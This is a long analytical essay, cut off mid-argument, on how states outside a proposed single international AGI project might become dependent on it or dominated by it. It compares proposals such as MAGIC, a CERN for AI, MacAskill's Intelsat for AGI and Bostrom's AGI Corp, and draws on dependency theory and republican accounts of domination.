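# Dependence and subordination of states outside a single AGI project

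## What a single AGI project would be, and who would stand outside it

A single AGI project is a proposed arrangement in which one consortium of states would be the only developer of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. The main argument for having only one project is safety. Companies or countries that race each other have a motive to cut corners, while a developer without rivals could slow down or stop when something looked wrong. But states outside the project, and members with little say in it, would be in a weak position because they would rely on a supplier they do not control for a technology that might come to be used throughout their economies. Supporters usually answer that the project would share its benefits, but whether sharing could make up for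 the difference in power is disputed.

### Technical background

There is no agreed test for AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets a higher bar, requiring the system to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. If such a system were built, a state without access to it would have to compete in nearly every trade with countries whose AI cost less than human labor.

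Developers train an AI model by passing enormous quantities of text, images and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights. A program keeps changing the weights until the network's outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and enough computers can run the model or train it further for purposes its makers never intended. "Frontier" models are the largest and most capable at a given time.

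Compute is the processing power needed to train and run a model. Researchers measure a training run by its total arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2×10²¹ operations and GPT-4 at about 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times more. Another jump of that size, which he thinks possible by 2030, would take tens of millions of top-end chips and five gigawatts of electricity. Compute interests governments because it is physical and few firms make it. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A group of states that controlled those few steps could decide who trains a frontier model.

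Most users never hold a model's weights. They reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which sends their requests over the internet to the owner's computers and returns the answers. The owner sets the price, limits what the model will do and can close the account. A state with API access therefore uses the model on terms that the owner can change overnight. If a state holds the weights and has the computers to run them, it can keep using the model after a dispute with the owner, although it may not get the next one.

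### The proposals

Some early thinking about joint AI development was meant to benefit outsiders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would bring cutting-edge systems to societies without the money, infrastructure or training to use them. They also described an AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. Neither body needed a monopoly. Ho and colleagues foresaw a problem also faced by later schemes, which is that much of the technology useful for development can be misused, and this could keep the Collaborative from distributing its systems widely.

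In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose an explicit monopoly. Only their consortium could train models above a set amount of compute, for which they suggest 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Signatory governments would require cloud-computing firms to block larger training runs, and the benefits would go to signatories. Hausenloy and colleagues want membership open to all nations, partly for fairness and partly because a moratorium works only if it covers everyone. A state that declined to sign would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policies against extinction risk, adopts the same consortium but refers to benefits distributed globally, a broader group than signatories.

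Many people call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory. Chatham House describes CERN as drawing public funds from 23 member states to supply equipment that physicists could not otherwise afford. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage defines a CERN for AI as a civilian effort that pools the resources of many countries and companies to serve the global interest, but he leaves open how many countries would take part and which ones. Belfield thinks the comparison is misleading because rival states can share CERN's research, which has no significant military use, whereas frontier AI is arguably a strategic asset. In his view, a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable.

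*Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European version. EU and associated European states would control the project with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, and tiers of membership would let other countries join later without exposing sensitive technology. The paper puts the budget at €35 billion over three years and lists benefit sharing among its principles. This would be a joint project, but hardly the only one. It would be an attempt by states that now buy their AI from abroad to develop some of their own.

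Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay in and receive technology and aircraft according to their tier. He expects Washington to make the decisions and to notify and consult allies, who would not have votes. Participating states would use the finished model through an API, or licensed bodies on their territory would hold the weights under monitoring. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. Belfield would exclude China because he considers the risk of espionage unacceptable. In a footnote, he sets out a moral case for sharing with the Global South, observes that many international agreements look more like deals, and leaves to further research what bargaining power poorer states might have.

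The last model is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how it worked. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises the idea for AGI, in which other countries would have real influence over a few decisions and the United States would run the rest. The plan is unusually specific about outsiders. Countries that gave up frontier training would receive a share of the income, restricted API access and promises about their sovereignty, while the others would lose all AI-related trade.

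One government could run a single AGI project alone. Hastings-Woodhouse analyses a project directly controlled by the US government, and notes that the government might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct scarce supplies, to take over the necessary compute and so end frontier training elsewhere in the country. Lawyers and officials could contest that reading of the Act. This scenario is a useful comparison with joint projects because every state except the US would be an outsider and have no treaty to appeal to.

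### Altman's three outcomes

A merger of this kind came up inside OpenAI in October 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, described to staff three ways the contest over the most advanced AI might end. The public account comes from The Information, a technology news outlet, which relied on people familiar with the talk. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* dates that report to 19 October, and Infobae places the meeting in the week of 13 October.

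One outcome was an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would audit powerful systems and track compute. In another, which Altman called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the leading laboratories would merge or work under one organisation, which would supply models to participating countries. In the third, which Altman called terrible, a single developer with a self-improving AI would grow rich enough to deny chips to all its rivals. Altman seemed to favour the inspectorate. According to Infobae, OpenAI plans to choose within a year which path to promote.

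This evidence is second-hand and comes from unnamed people, so it should carry modest weight. The reported preference does fit OpenAI's public position. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that in June Altman and his chief researcher called for an international body able to slow frontier development. The label "Demis plan" is a less reliable guide to Hassabis's views. Inc. Russia traces the idea to things he said about ten years ago, and Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* describes his own July 2026 proposal as an American standards body that would test models from separate companies. For outsiders, the important words in the accounts are "participating countries". The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* uses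 much the same phrase, and none of these retellings mentions supply to anyone else.

### Where things stand now

No single AGI project exists today, and competing companies build frontier AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a joint standards authority, which Infobae expects to start around the end of 2026, but it would regulate its members rather than build AI. Europe has no CERN for AI. The Centre for Future Generations thinks that RAISE, a European Union scheme for AI in science, could grow into the research part of one, while *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece in Science|Business, argues that the Union's initiatives fall far short.

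The capacity to build frontier AI is already in few hands. By one recent estimate, about 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States and China, with about 75 percent in the United States alone. Belfield counted only four or five technology giants, along with their partner AI companies, that could work at the frontier in 2024. Most states have no frontier industry to lose, so a single project would instead deprive them of their present choice among several suppliers and the chance of becoming one. The concentration is less complete further up the supply chain, where American designers and cloud firms rely on manufacturers in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

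### Four places a state could occupy

A *lead state* has enough votes, infrastructure or legal authority to decide most matters in the project. The United States would be the lead state in Belfield's partnership and in Forethought's plan, which gives it 52 percent of the votes. MAGIC is designed to have no lead state, although Hausenloy and colleagues imagine powerful countries such as the United States and China championing it.

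A *junior member* belongs to the project but has no vote, or has a vote that cannot decide or block anything important. Britain or Canada would be junior members under Belfield's scheme. He thinks they would still have some influence, since they could object, or take their money, scientists and energy elsewhere. MAGIC might well produce many junior members. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that security could require broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research. A country that took part only in the moratorium would have given up its own AGI programme without entering the common one.

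In Forethought's plan, a *non-member in good standing* is a country that stays outside the project, gives up frontier training and receives promised benefits in return. Most countries would lose little at first, because they have no such training to stop. But they would also give up the option to start later, and the value of that option is hard to judge in advance.

A *non-member not in good standing* gets no benefits and faces restrictions. The plans differ a good deal on how a state acquires this status. Forethought's plan bases it on conduct, such as unauthorised training or cyberattacks on members, although the members would vote on who qualifies. Under MAGIC, refusing to sign is enough. Belfield's partnership excludes China because it is an adversary, and specifies no conduct by China that would end the exclusion.

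### Dependence, subordination and domination

Dependence and subordination are different problems, though people use the words loosely. A state depends on the project if it cannot replace what the project supplies without unbearable expense or hardship. Britain depends on the United States in this way for the Trident missiles that its nuclear submarines carry.

Subordination begins when a state has to fit its policy to the project's wishes because refusing would do it too much harm. Similarly, a farmer who sells everything to one supermarket chain will plant the variety that the chain's buyer prefers. European governments were in something like this position in the early 1960s. They considered threatening to build a rival to the American satellite system, realised that their technology was not good enough, and, according to Forethought, negotiated for the best deal they could get. Dependence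 does not always lead to subordination, because a dependent state can still refuse if its supplier needs something from it just as badly.

Domination means exposure to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other uses it. A tenant whose landlord may evict him without giving a reason lives under domination even if the landlord is kind and the rent is low. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, had no part in its decisions, and found after the war that the United States would not give them access to the bomb. They were exposed to American power before that refusal, and would have been even if the United States had chosen to share the bomb.

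There are four main positions on what a single AGI project would mean for the states outside it. Supporters think a monopoly that shares its benefits is the best deal outsiders can realistically get, because the likely alternative is control by one country or a few companies with no duty to share. Critics concerned with domination argue that outsiders would be subordinate however much they received, because the project would still hold power over them. Others doubt that outsiders would be so helpless, because they could still use chips, talent, markets and openly published models to bargain. Developing countries ask for the means to build and run AI at home and a voice in the rules, as well as access to systems that others have made.

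## The case that a monopoly with shared benefits is the best available deal

People who favour a shared monopoly argue that the states outside it would do worse under any likely alternative. They rarely claim that it would be fair to those states. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this argument in Forethought's January 2026 plan, where he writes that whether an international project is desirable "depends on what the realistic alternatives are".

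MacAskill considers a project run by the US government alone, private companies under regulation, and a project led by the United Nations. He concedes that the UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but he thinks it less feasible and prone to stalemate in the Security Council. For most states, the comparison between a joint project and an American one matters more. Governments in a joint project could restrain each other, and they would be more likely than the US alone to sign a formal agreement to share benefits. MacAskill argues that if the United States built AGI by itself, other countries would have little control over it and a weak claim on its benefits, and at worst would risk "total disempowerment".

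### Time for safety, and less reason to steal

MacAskill thinks a monopoly's freedom to pause, even for a few months at a time, could be hugely valuable once AI systems begin to speed up AI research, because those systems could then do much of the safety work. A monopoly could also develop the less dangerous uses first, ban some uses outright, and guard its weights more easily.

In the economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize, while the lab bears only part of the risk of catastrophe that its speed adds. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that set the same share for all three would stretch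 this to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not offer them as estimates.

Gan's results support delay better than they support a monopoly. A monopoly would end the contest for the prize, which drives most of the racing, but the 69 months come from a rule binding labs that remain separate. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the same pace if each published its capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely, and foreign rivals read the releases too, so the full effect is unlikely. Still, either the rule or publication would leave an outside state with a choice of suppliers, which it would lose under a monopoly.

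Another argument for sharing, made by MacAskill, is that countries outside the project would have less reason to steal model weights, spy, race or provoke a crisis if they gained from it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AGI led quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, whoever controlled the project could automate almost the whole economy, raise an army and disarm every other power. The project would then be a world government in practice. States that saw this coming might steal the weights, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centers. The note therefore recommends giving outsiders major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

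GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* includes a milder version of the same idea, in which sharing could temper competition by making "losing" an AI race seem less bad. A government that expects to do tolerably well in second place has less reason to take risks to come first. This argument doesn't depend on believing in an AI world government.

### MacAskill's proposal

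MacAskill calls his proposed organisation "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite consortium. Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the semiconductor chain. Taiwan also belongs to that chain, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join. China and any other government that bought equity and accepted the rules could join later as ordinary members. Taiwan could invest under the name Chinese Taipei. Companies worth more than $1 trillion could also invest, but without votes.

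Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, about fifty times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, unless the project approved the run and checked that the model would not be able to automate much AI research. The project could change this threshold. Members would pay for development, receive profits in proportion to their investment, have some influence over decisions, and be allowed to buy frontier chips. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States, with 52 percent, would decide most matters. To guard against an American takeover, MacAskill suggests giving the leadership of every founding member a kill switch and encrypting the weights so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty at the end of the plan includes neither measure. Its only physical safeguard is a requirement that half of the computing power be outside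 the United States.

A non-member would be in good standing if it had verifiably not tried to train above the threshold without permission, and had not committed cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In his summary, MacAskill offers such a state cheap, restricted API access, the right to trade in AI-related products, a commitment that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of equity. The treaty text drops the word "cheap" and lets the state purchase access only to models the project has chosen to open up, but it adds a promise of "a fair share of newly-valuable resources". MacAskill does not define these resources, although *AGI and World Government* mentions resources in space.

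Only members would receive frontier chips, which MacAskill counts as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, or better. A non-member state in good standing that wanted to run large models on its own soil would have to use older or weaker hardware, and most such states would probably use the project's API instead.

States not in good standing would receive none of this, and if AI came to do most of the world's work, the ban on AI-related trade with them could cover most trade. Members would decide by a two-thirds majority of votes who was in good standing, and would need the same majority to turn away an applicant or amend the treaty. An outside state could meet every condition as it understood them and still lose its standing in a vote where it had almost no weight. The terms are also temporary. MacAskill wants a definitive agreement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, so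 outsiders would have to renegotiate when the project might be far stronger than them.

MacAskill, whose plan is the most detailed version of this bargain, calls its founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and adds that "we aren't happy about this". He argues that the plan may still be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI, given what the US government would accept. He describes it as work in progress that he does not currently intend to pursue. In a footnote he says he has become more hesitant since first writing it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems safe.

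### What the equity would be worth

MacAskill reserves 10 percent of the equity for countries in good standing, dividing half of it equally among them and half by population. If *N* countries are eligible, a country with a fraction *p* of their combined population would hold 5%/*N* + 5% × *p* of the equity.

Suppose 150 countries qualify. A country with 1 percent of their combined population gets 0.033 percent of the project from the equal half and 0.05 percent from the population half, or about 0.083 percent in total. To turn this into income, suppose also that the 150 countries have 6 billion people and that the project pays out all its profits. The table shows the result for countries of three sizes, at annual profits of $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Profits of $10 trillion would be a little under a tenth of current annual world output.

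| Population | Share of equity | Yearly income per head at $1 trillion profit | Yearly income per head at $10 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 0.034% | $564 | $5,640 |
| 60 million | 0.083% | $14 | $139 |
| 1.2 billion | 1.03% | $9 | $86 |

Very small states would do well, because the half divided equally among states ignores their size. Almost everyone else lives in a country that would receive little. In a country of 60 million people with an average income of $5,000, even the higher profit would add less than 3 percent to that income. Americans would receive about $1,500 each at the lower profit and about $15,000 at the higher one, although, unlike outsiders, they would have paid for their equity.

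Part of the payment would also be the outsiders' own money, because the project's profits would come partly from firms and governments in these same 150 countries. If the country of 60 million spent $50 a head on API access, a dividend of $14 would amount to a discount. The more the project charged, the larger the profits it would share. The equity pool therefore seems to be a minor part of the bargain for most people, though the bargain could still be a good one, since access to AGI could be worth far more than the dividend.

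### Bostrom's alternative

Foreigners might instead get a share of the benefits by buying stock. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that AGI be developed by companies whose shares people and governments all over the world can own. He takes no side on whether there should be one company or several, but he works through an example with one, "AGI Corp", which is publicly traded and based in the United States. Cooperating governments might help it gain a large lead, for instance by restricting its competitors' access to chips. Rival powers could invest, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. Some shares would carry many more votes than others, and Bostrom suggests that these might go only to citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI.

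Shares in AGI Corp would give outsiders a property right under company law that courts already know how to apply. Outsiders would also have allies inside the host country, because rich and influential Americans who had invested in the company would have their own reasons to oppose a government seizure. Other governments could regulate the company's products at home and, as a last resort, seize any of its data centers on their territory. Bostrom points out that a nationalised American project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people from ownership. He compares the two forms of ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.96 for the American project, even if all Americans have equal stakes, and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership. Both are very unequal, but stock ownership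 is slightly less so. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what realistic arrangement would give them more.

As the host state, the US could still stop AGI Corp from developing or selling a product, vet its technical staff, restrict exports and tax its profits. It would promise only not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom thinks the US might well restrict sales abroad for military reasons. A foreign government could then own part of AGI Corp while its country was barred from buying the company's best product.

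Even the promise against seizure is open to doubt. *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, reports the objection that the US government may be unable to make it credible. Bostrom replies that this bears on whether anyone will adopt the model, not on whether it is desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the country to honour its financial commitments. The bond market is weak evidence here, because the United States honours its bonds partly to be able to borrow again, and a government with AGI might not need foreign lenders. Some of Bostrom's other safeguards would not depend on trust. For example, data centers could be built to shut down unless a minimum number of countries regularly sent them coded messages.

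Wei Dai, a commenter on the paper, also finds it hard to accept a huge windfall for founders and early investors whom he blames for making AI more dangerous. Bostrom replies that governments could add higher tax brackets, such as an extra 10 percent on gains above $1 trillion. But most of that revenue would go to the host state, and Bostrom lists taxation among the reasons other countries might prefer an Intelsat-style project.

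The two plans also treat poor countries differently. MacAskill would give the country of 60 million its 0.083 percent free. Under Bostrom's plan, the same stake would cost about $4.2 billion, or $70 a person, if AGI Corp were worth $5 trillion. The country would have to buy it before anyone knew whether the investment would pay off. Bostrom hopes that charities and public funds might buy shares for people who cannot afford them. Shareholders would have a firmer legal claim than countries in MacAskill's plan, whose members could vote a country out of good standing and so end its payments.

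### Whether one country or one company is the real alternative

The argument so far assumes that outsiders have no better option than a monopoly they do not control. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by MacAskill's own institute, Forethought, challenges that assumption. It concludes, with considerable doubt, that centralising Western development is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. A single project would not face the pressure that competition puts on companies to sell better products to more people at lower prices, so the rest of the world would have worse access to advanced AI. According to the note, governments could feasibly regulate away much of the harm from racing. A single project could license many companies to adapt its models and compete to sell them, but its managers could end that policy at any time without losing customers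 to a rival.

*AGI and World Government* replies that a government would probably take control of a company on its territory that was becoming immensely powerful. The world would then get a national project anyway, put together in haste and without other countries. This is plausible if AI improves very fast and one developer gets far ahead. The same note lists another possibility, in which progress is slower and competitors catch up within months. In that case, no company may ever look threatening enough to seize, and outsiders could keep choosing among several suppliers.

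Supporters of a monopoly can also point out that competition in AI has so far been regulated very little. In September 2026 six leading American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it does not slow the race, because each lab still gains just as much by going faster. An outside state that wants a safe and gradual transition cannot count on the present market to provide one.

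But a treaty monopoly does not exist either, and it would need more political agreement than a speed limit. Governments able to ban frontier training everywhere outside one project could presumably cap it in every lab instead. Bostrom makes a similar point about a CERN for AGI, which he thinks would have a monopoly only if all capable states agreed to give up their own efforts. He asks why, if they were willing to do that, we should assume they would accept only one design. MacAskill's best answer is that a single project could secure its weights more easily. That is an advantage for safety, but not a reason to think outsiders would be worse off under a cap.

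### Whether sharing would prevent theft and racing

The evidence for this part of the case is thin, and its supporters claim little for it. Bostrom says that letting rivals buy shares is certainly not enough at present to make them abandon their own projects, though it might reduce the projects' urgency or scale. Forethought's 2024 note instead argues that a single Western project would be harder to steal from but a more valuable target, and that China would probably respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the weights.

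The argument also favours some outsiders over others. MacAskill is most concerned about countries that could steal weights or compete by cutting corners, and few of the 150 could do either. A project that shared only to protect itself would share with the dangerous states and could neglect the rest. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a broader motive for sharing technology, which is to persuade states without frontier AI to sign an agreement. Even a weak state has something to offer in that case, because developers could evade a ban on training wherever a government was willing to host an unapproved data center. Belfield sees a similar exchange in the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty under which poorer countries receive benefits in return for access to their genetic resources. A country that nobody would choose for a data center would have little to offer and would have to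 rely on the members' sense of fairness.

Money is unlikely to be decisive for the strong states. A country of 1.2 billion people would receive about $10 billion a year from the equity pool at the lower profit level, which is small compared with the fear of living under another power's world government. The promise to respect the country's sovereignty would matter much more. But that fear only makes sense if the project could become strong enough to overrule everyone else, and a project that strong could break the promise with few consequences.

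## The case that outsiders would be subordinate however much they receive

Critics of a single AGI project make two arguments that are easily confused. The economic argument is that the project would keep most of the gains from trade, because it would sell something nobody else could make. The political argument is that a state is not free if it relies on a supply that somebody else can cut off at will, even if nobody ever does. Giving outside states a larger share of the profits would partly answer the economic argument, but not the political one.

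### Why poor exporters might not share in progress

In *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch (1950) argued that countries exporting food and raw materials had not shared in the gains from industrial progress. He called these countries the periphery and the industrial countries the centre. Many economists in the 1940s thought the periphery needed no industries of its own, because rising factory productivity would make the manufactured goods it bought cheaper. But in the British trade figures Prebisch used, a quantity of raw materials that bought 100 units of manufactured goods in the late 1870s bought only about 64 in the late 1930s. Productivity had risen faster in industry than in farming and mining, so the same quantity should have bought more.

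Prebisch illustrated the problem with invented numbers. Suppose that productivity rises by 20 percent in farming and 60 percent in manufacturing, and that finished products draw equally on both. If prices fall as costs fall, farmers and manufacturers can each buy 40 percent more finished products than before. But if manufacturing incomes rise by 80 percent, more than productivity, while farm incomes rise by only 20 percent, in line with productivity, farmers can buy 12 percent more and manufacturers 68 percent more. Farmers are still better off than before, but most of the gain goes to manufacturers.

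He thought the business cycle produced this result. In a boom, workers at the centre win higher wages, partly through their unions. In the slump that follows, they resist cuts, so raw material prices are pushed down instead, because the producers are too badly organised to resist. Hans Singer, an economist at the United Nations, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, and economists now call the idea the Prebisch–Singer thesis. The essay caused a stir when Prebisch presented it in Havana in 1949, according to *Essential works*, a guide from ECLAC, the UN commission that published the essay.

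Later evidence on the terms of trade, meaning the price of a country's exports relative to its imports, is mixed. Prebisch regretted that his figures ignored differences in the quality of manufactured goods. *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis*, by Harvey, Kellard and colleagues (2010), examined 25 commodities over four centuries and found a significant downward trend in the relative prices of 11, over all or part of the period. Their *Long-Run Commodity Prices, Economic Growth and Interest Rates* (2016) combined commodities into one index and found a long decline interrupted by breaks. *Trends and Cycles in Real Commodity Prices*, however, refers to a boom in the periphery's terms of trade during the nineteenth century. The thesis seems to hold for some goods in some periods, which makes it a poor guide to what a particular exporter will earn.

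The comparison with AI depends less on that trend than on one explanation for it, which is that many competing sellers of raw materials faced a few large manufacturers. A single AGI project would be an extreme case, with one seller and the rest of the world as its customers.

### Growth that stays dependent

Frank (1966), in *The Development of Underdevelopment*, made a stronger claim than Prebisch. He argued that the same process had made some countries rich and others poor, so the poor ones were not just at an earlier stage of development. His example was Brazil, where the Northeast, Minas Gerais and the North had each prospered as exporters. When their markets or productivity declined, investors lost interest and the regions sank into poverty. Frank expected São Paulo's factories to run into limits too. He concluded that poor countries could now develop only by avoiding most of these ties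 to rich ones.

Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a sociologist who later became president of Brazil, thought this was a mistake. Cardoso (1972) observed that American companies were moving their foreign investment into manufacturing, which rose from 32 percent of the total in 1950 to 41 percent in 1968. Firms such as Volkswagen and General Motors were building factories in Latin America to sell to people there, so they needed local customers with money. A country could therefore grow and still be dependent. Brazil remained dependent because the technology in its new factories came from abroad, mostly from the United States. When governments limited the profits that foreign companies could send home, the companies took their returns as royalties and licence fees.

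Cardoso also noticed that this kind of growth divides a country. Local business partners, officials and even some workers benefit from the foreign firms, so they have little reason to join a national campaign against those firms. One of the main claims in *Dependency Analysis of Latin America*, a critical survey of the school, is that dependence extends to a country's own decision-making.

Wallerstein (1974), in *Dependence in an Interdependent World*, described the world economy as a single system with a core, a periphery and a semi-periphery in between. Core and periphery differ in their wages and profits rather than in which goods they make. In the sixteenth century Poland sold wheat to Holland and bought textiles, but by the twentieth century poor countries often made textiles and rich ones exported wheat. Wallerstein thought that individual countries could rise only while others fell.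 He thought the semi-periphery kept the system stable because its members compare themselves more with those below than with those above.

### What would change under an AI monopoly

As the only seller, the project could choose its price. Suppose an insurer in Kenya can settle a claim for $40 using an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and the project's model can do the same job with $2 of computing. If several companies sold the better model, competition would push its price down towards $2. The project, as a monopoly, could charge almost $40, and if its costs halved it would have no reason to pass on the saving. The insurer would be no worse off, but it would gain very little unless a treaty capped the price.

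Not every exporter would suffer. If AI made software, design and office work abundant, land, copper and other things that AI cannot multiply might become relatively more expensive. A country that exports copper could see its terms of trade improve, while one that relies on call centres lost its market. That would reverse the Prebisch–Singer thesis for some of the countries it was meant to describe.

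Profits would leave outside countries much as royalties did in Cardoso's account, but those countries would keep less. Volkswagen needed a factory, workers and local suppliers in Brazil, and the Brazilian government could tax or seize the factory. The project would need only an internet connection to sell API access. If it paid a dividend, some of the money would return, although most people would receive little under Forethought's plan.

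AI skills would tend to concentrate where the project builds its models. Engineers in outside countries could learn to apply those models but not to build frontier ones, and the most ambitious would have a reason to emigrate. Many already do, even without a monopoly. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI talent moves abroad.

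Poor countries could also lose the advantage of low wages. In Wallerstein's account, rising wages in the core encourage investors to move production to the semi-periphery. If AI worked more cheaply than people anywhere, investors would have much less reason to move it. Andersson Lipcsey (2023), in *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics*, reviewed the research on trade, most of which suggested that companies bring production home as machines replace cheap labor. The review cites a 2018 McKinsey forecast that the gain from AI by 2030 would be about 20 percent of output in advanced economies and less than 10 percent in the least advanced. That forecast predates today's systems, and the review also includes some evidence that AI can help exporters, such as a study in which machine translation increased international trade on eBay by 10.9 percent.

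The loss of the wage advantage is a poor argument against a monopoly in particular, since competing companies selling the same AI would also cause it, perhaps sooner because they would charge less. Unlike them, a monopoly would keep prices high and stop outsiders from learning to make the product.

Wallerstein's point about the middle tier applies well here. South Korea or the Netherlands might have little say in Forethought's project but would receive frontier chips and profits that most countries would not. States in good standing would in turn be better off than states that were not. Each group would have something to lose by allying with the group below it, so the project might face less organised opposition than its unequal terms would suggest.

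### South Korea, Taiwan and the way out

In 1960, South Korea was about as poor as Ghana. It is now rich and makes memory chips that AI data centers need. Taiwan started from a similar position and now makes most of the world's most advanced processors. Both developed by exporting to rich countries and buying their technology, which is close to the opposite of what Frank recommended. Defenders of dependency theory can answer that the United States had Cold War reasons to help both, and that Wallerstein always allowed for a few countries to climb. But treating every success as an exception makes the theory much less convincing.

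Bill Warren, a British Marxist, had attacked the theory on these grounds in 1973, also in *New Left Review*. He argued that capitalist industry was growing quickly in much of the Third World, that foreign investment generally helped it, and that the main obstacles to its growth were internal. He also thought independent governments could use the rivalry between foreign powers and companies to get better terms.

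These objections seriously weaken the claim that trade with richer countries keeps poor ones poor, but they do much less to support the case for an AI monopoly. Taiwan's state research institute licensed its first chip technology from the American company RCA in 1976, and Samsung bought an early memory-chip design from another American firm, Micron, in 1983. Both could have tried other sellers, and no treaty barred them from becoming competitors. Prebisch himself wrote that modern techniques were open to anyone with the capacity and perseverance to master them. A single project that banned frontier training elsewhere would deliberately stop other countries from becoming competitors this way, and their governments would have no rival supplier to turn to for better terms.

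Still, a country does not have to make everything to prosper. South Korea became rich without building large passenger jets. An outside state might likewise prosper by using the project's AI well instead of building its own, if the price let its own firms make a profit. The main uncertainty in the economic argument is whether AI is more like passenger jets or more like industry as a whole. The argument that outsiders would be dependent grows stronger as AI takes over more of the economy.

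### Writing on AI and digital colonialism

Several recent authors apply these ideas to current AI. Okolo and Raji describe a "technological colonialism" in which countries of the Global Majority, their term for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, have to adopt systems that foreigners designed for other conditions. Citing other sources, they report that the United States has almost half of the world's data centers, and that China holds 69.7 percent of AI patents and the United States 14.2 percent. They also cite figures of 37 percent for internet use in Africa and 67 percent worldwide.

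Figures like these show that a few countries are far ahead, but not that the others depend on them or that trade with the leaders holds the others back. The patent figure even fits Warren's view better than Frank's, because China was a poor country when both men were writing. The low rate of internet access also suggests that many people in poor countries are too badly connected to depend on anybody's AI.

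Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, comes closer to measuring dependence. She reports that 90 percent of India's AI computing runs on American servers, and that all of the more than 38,000 AI chips in India's national programme are foreign. These figures show how much India would have to replace, although she does not estimate the cost or time.

In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) suggests that the more important division may be between governments and companies rather than between North and South, since industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford researchers tracked in 2022. If he is right, much of the core is in a weak position too, and an intergovernmental project might return some control to its members, but not necessarily to other states. Chesterman cites a UN finding that all the G7 countries belong to every one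 of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred states belong to none.

### The argument from domination

The political argument would hold even if all of this economics were wrong. It uses the idea of domination from the philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), under which even a kind landlord dominates a tenant he can evict at will. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Frank Lovett gives three conditions for domination: the weaker party depends on the relationship, in that it would lose a lot by leaving; the other party has more power; and no effective rules or procedures known to both constrain how that power is used. All three are matters of degree.

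Applied to a single AGI project, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Outside states cannot do without the project's AI at a cost they can bear.
2. The project can withdraw that AI, or make it worse, whenever it chooses.
3. No effective rule constrains the choice.
4. Anyone who holds such a power over a state that cannot do without the supply dominates that state.
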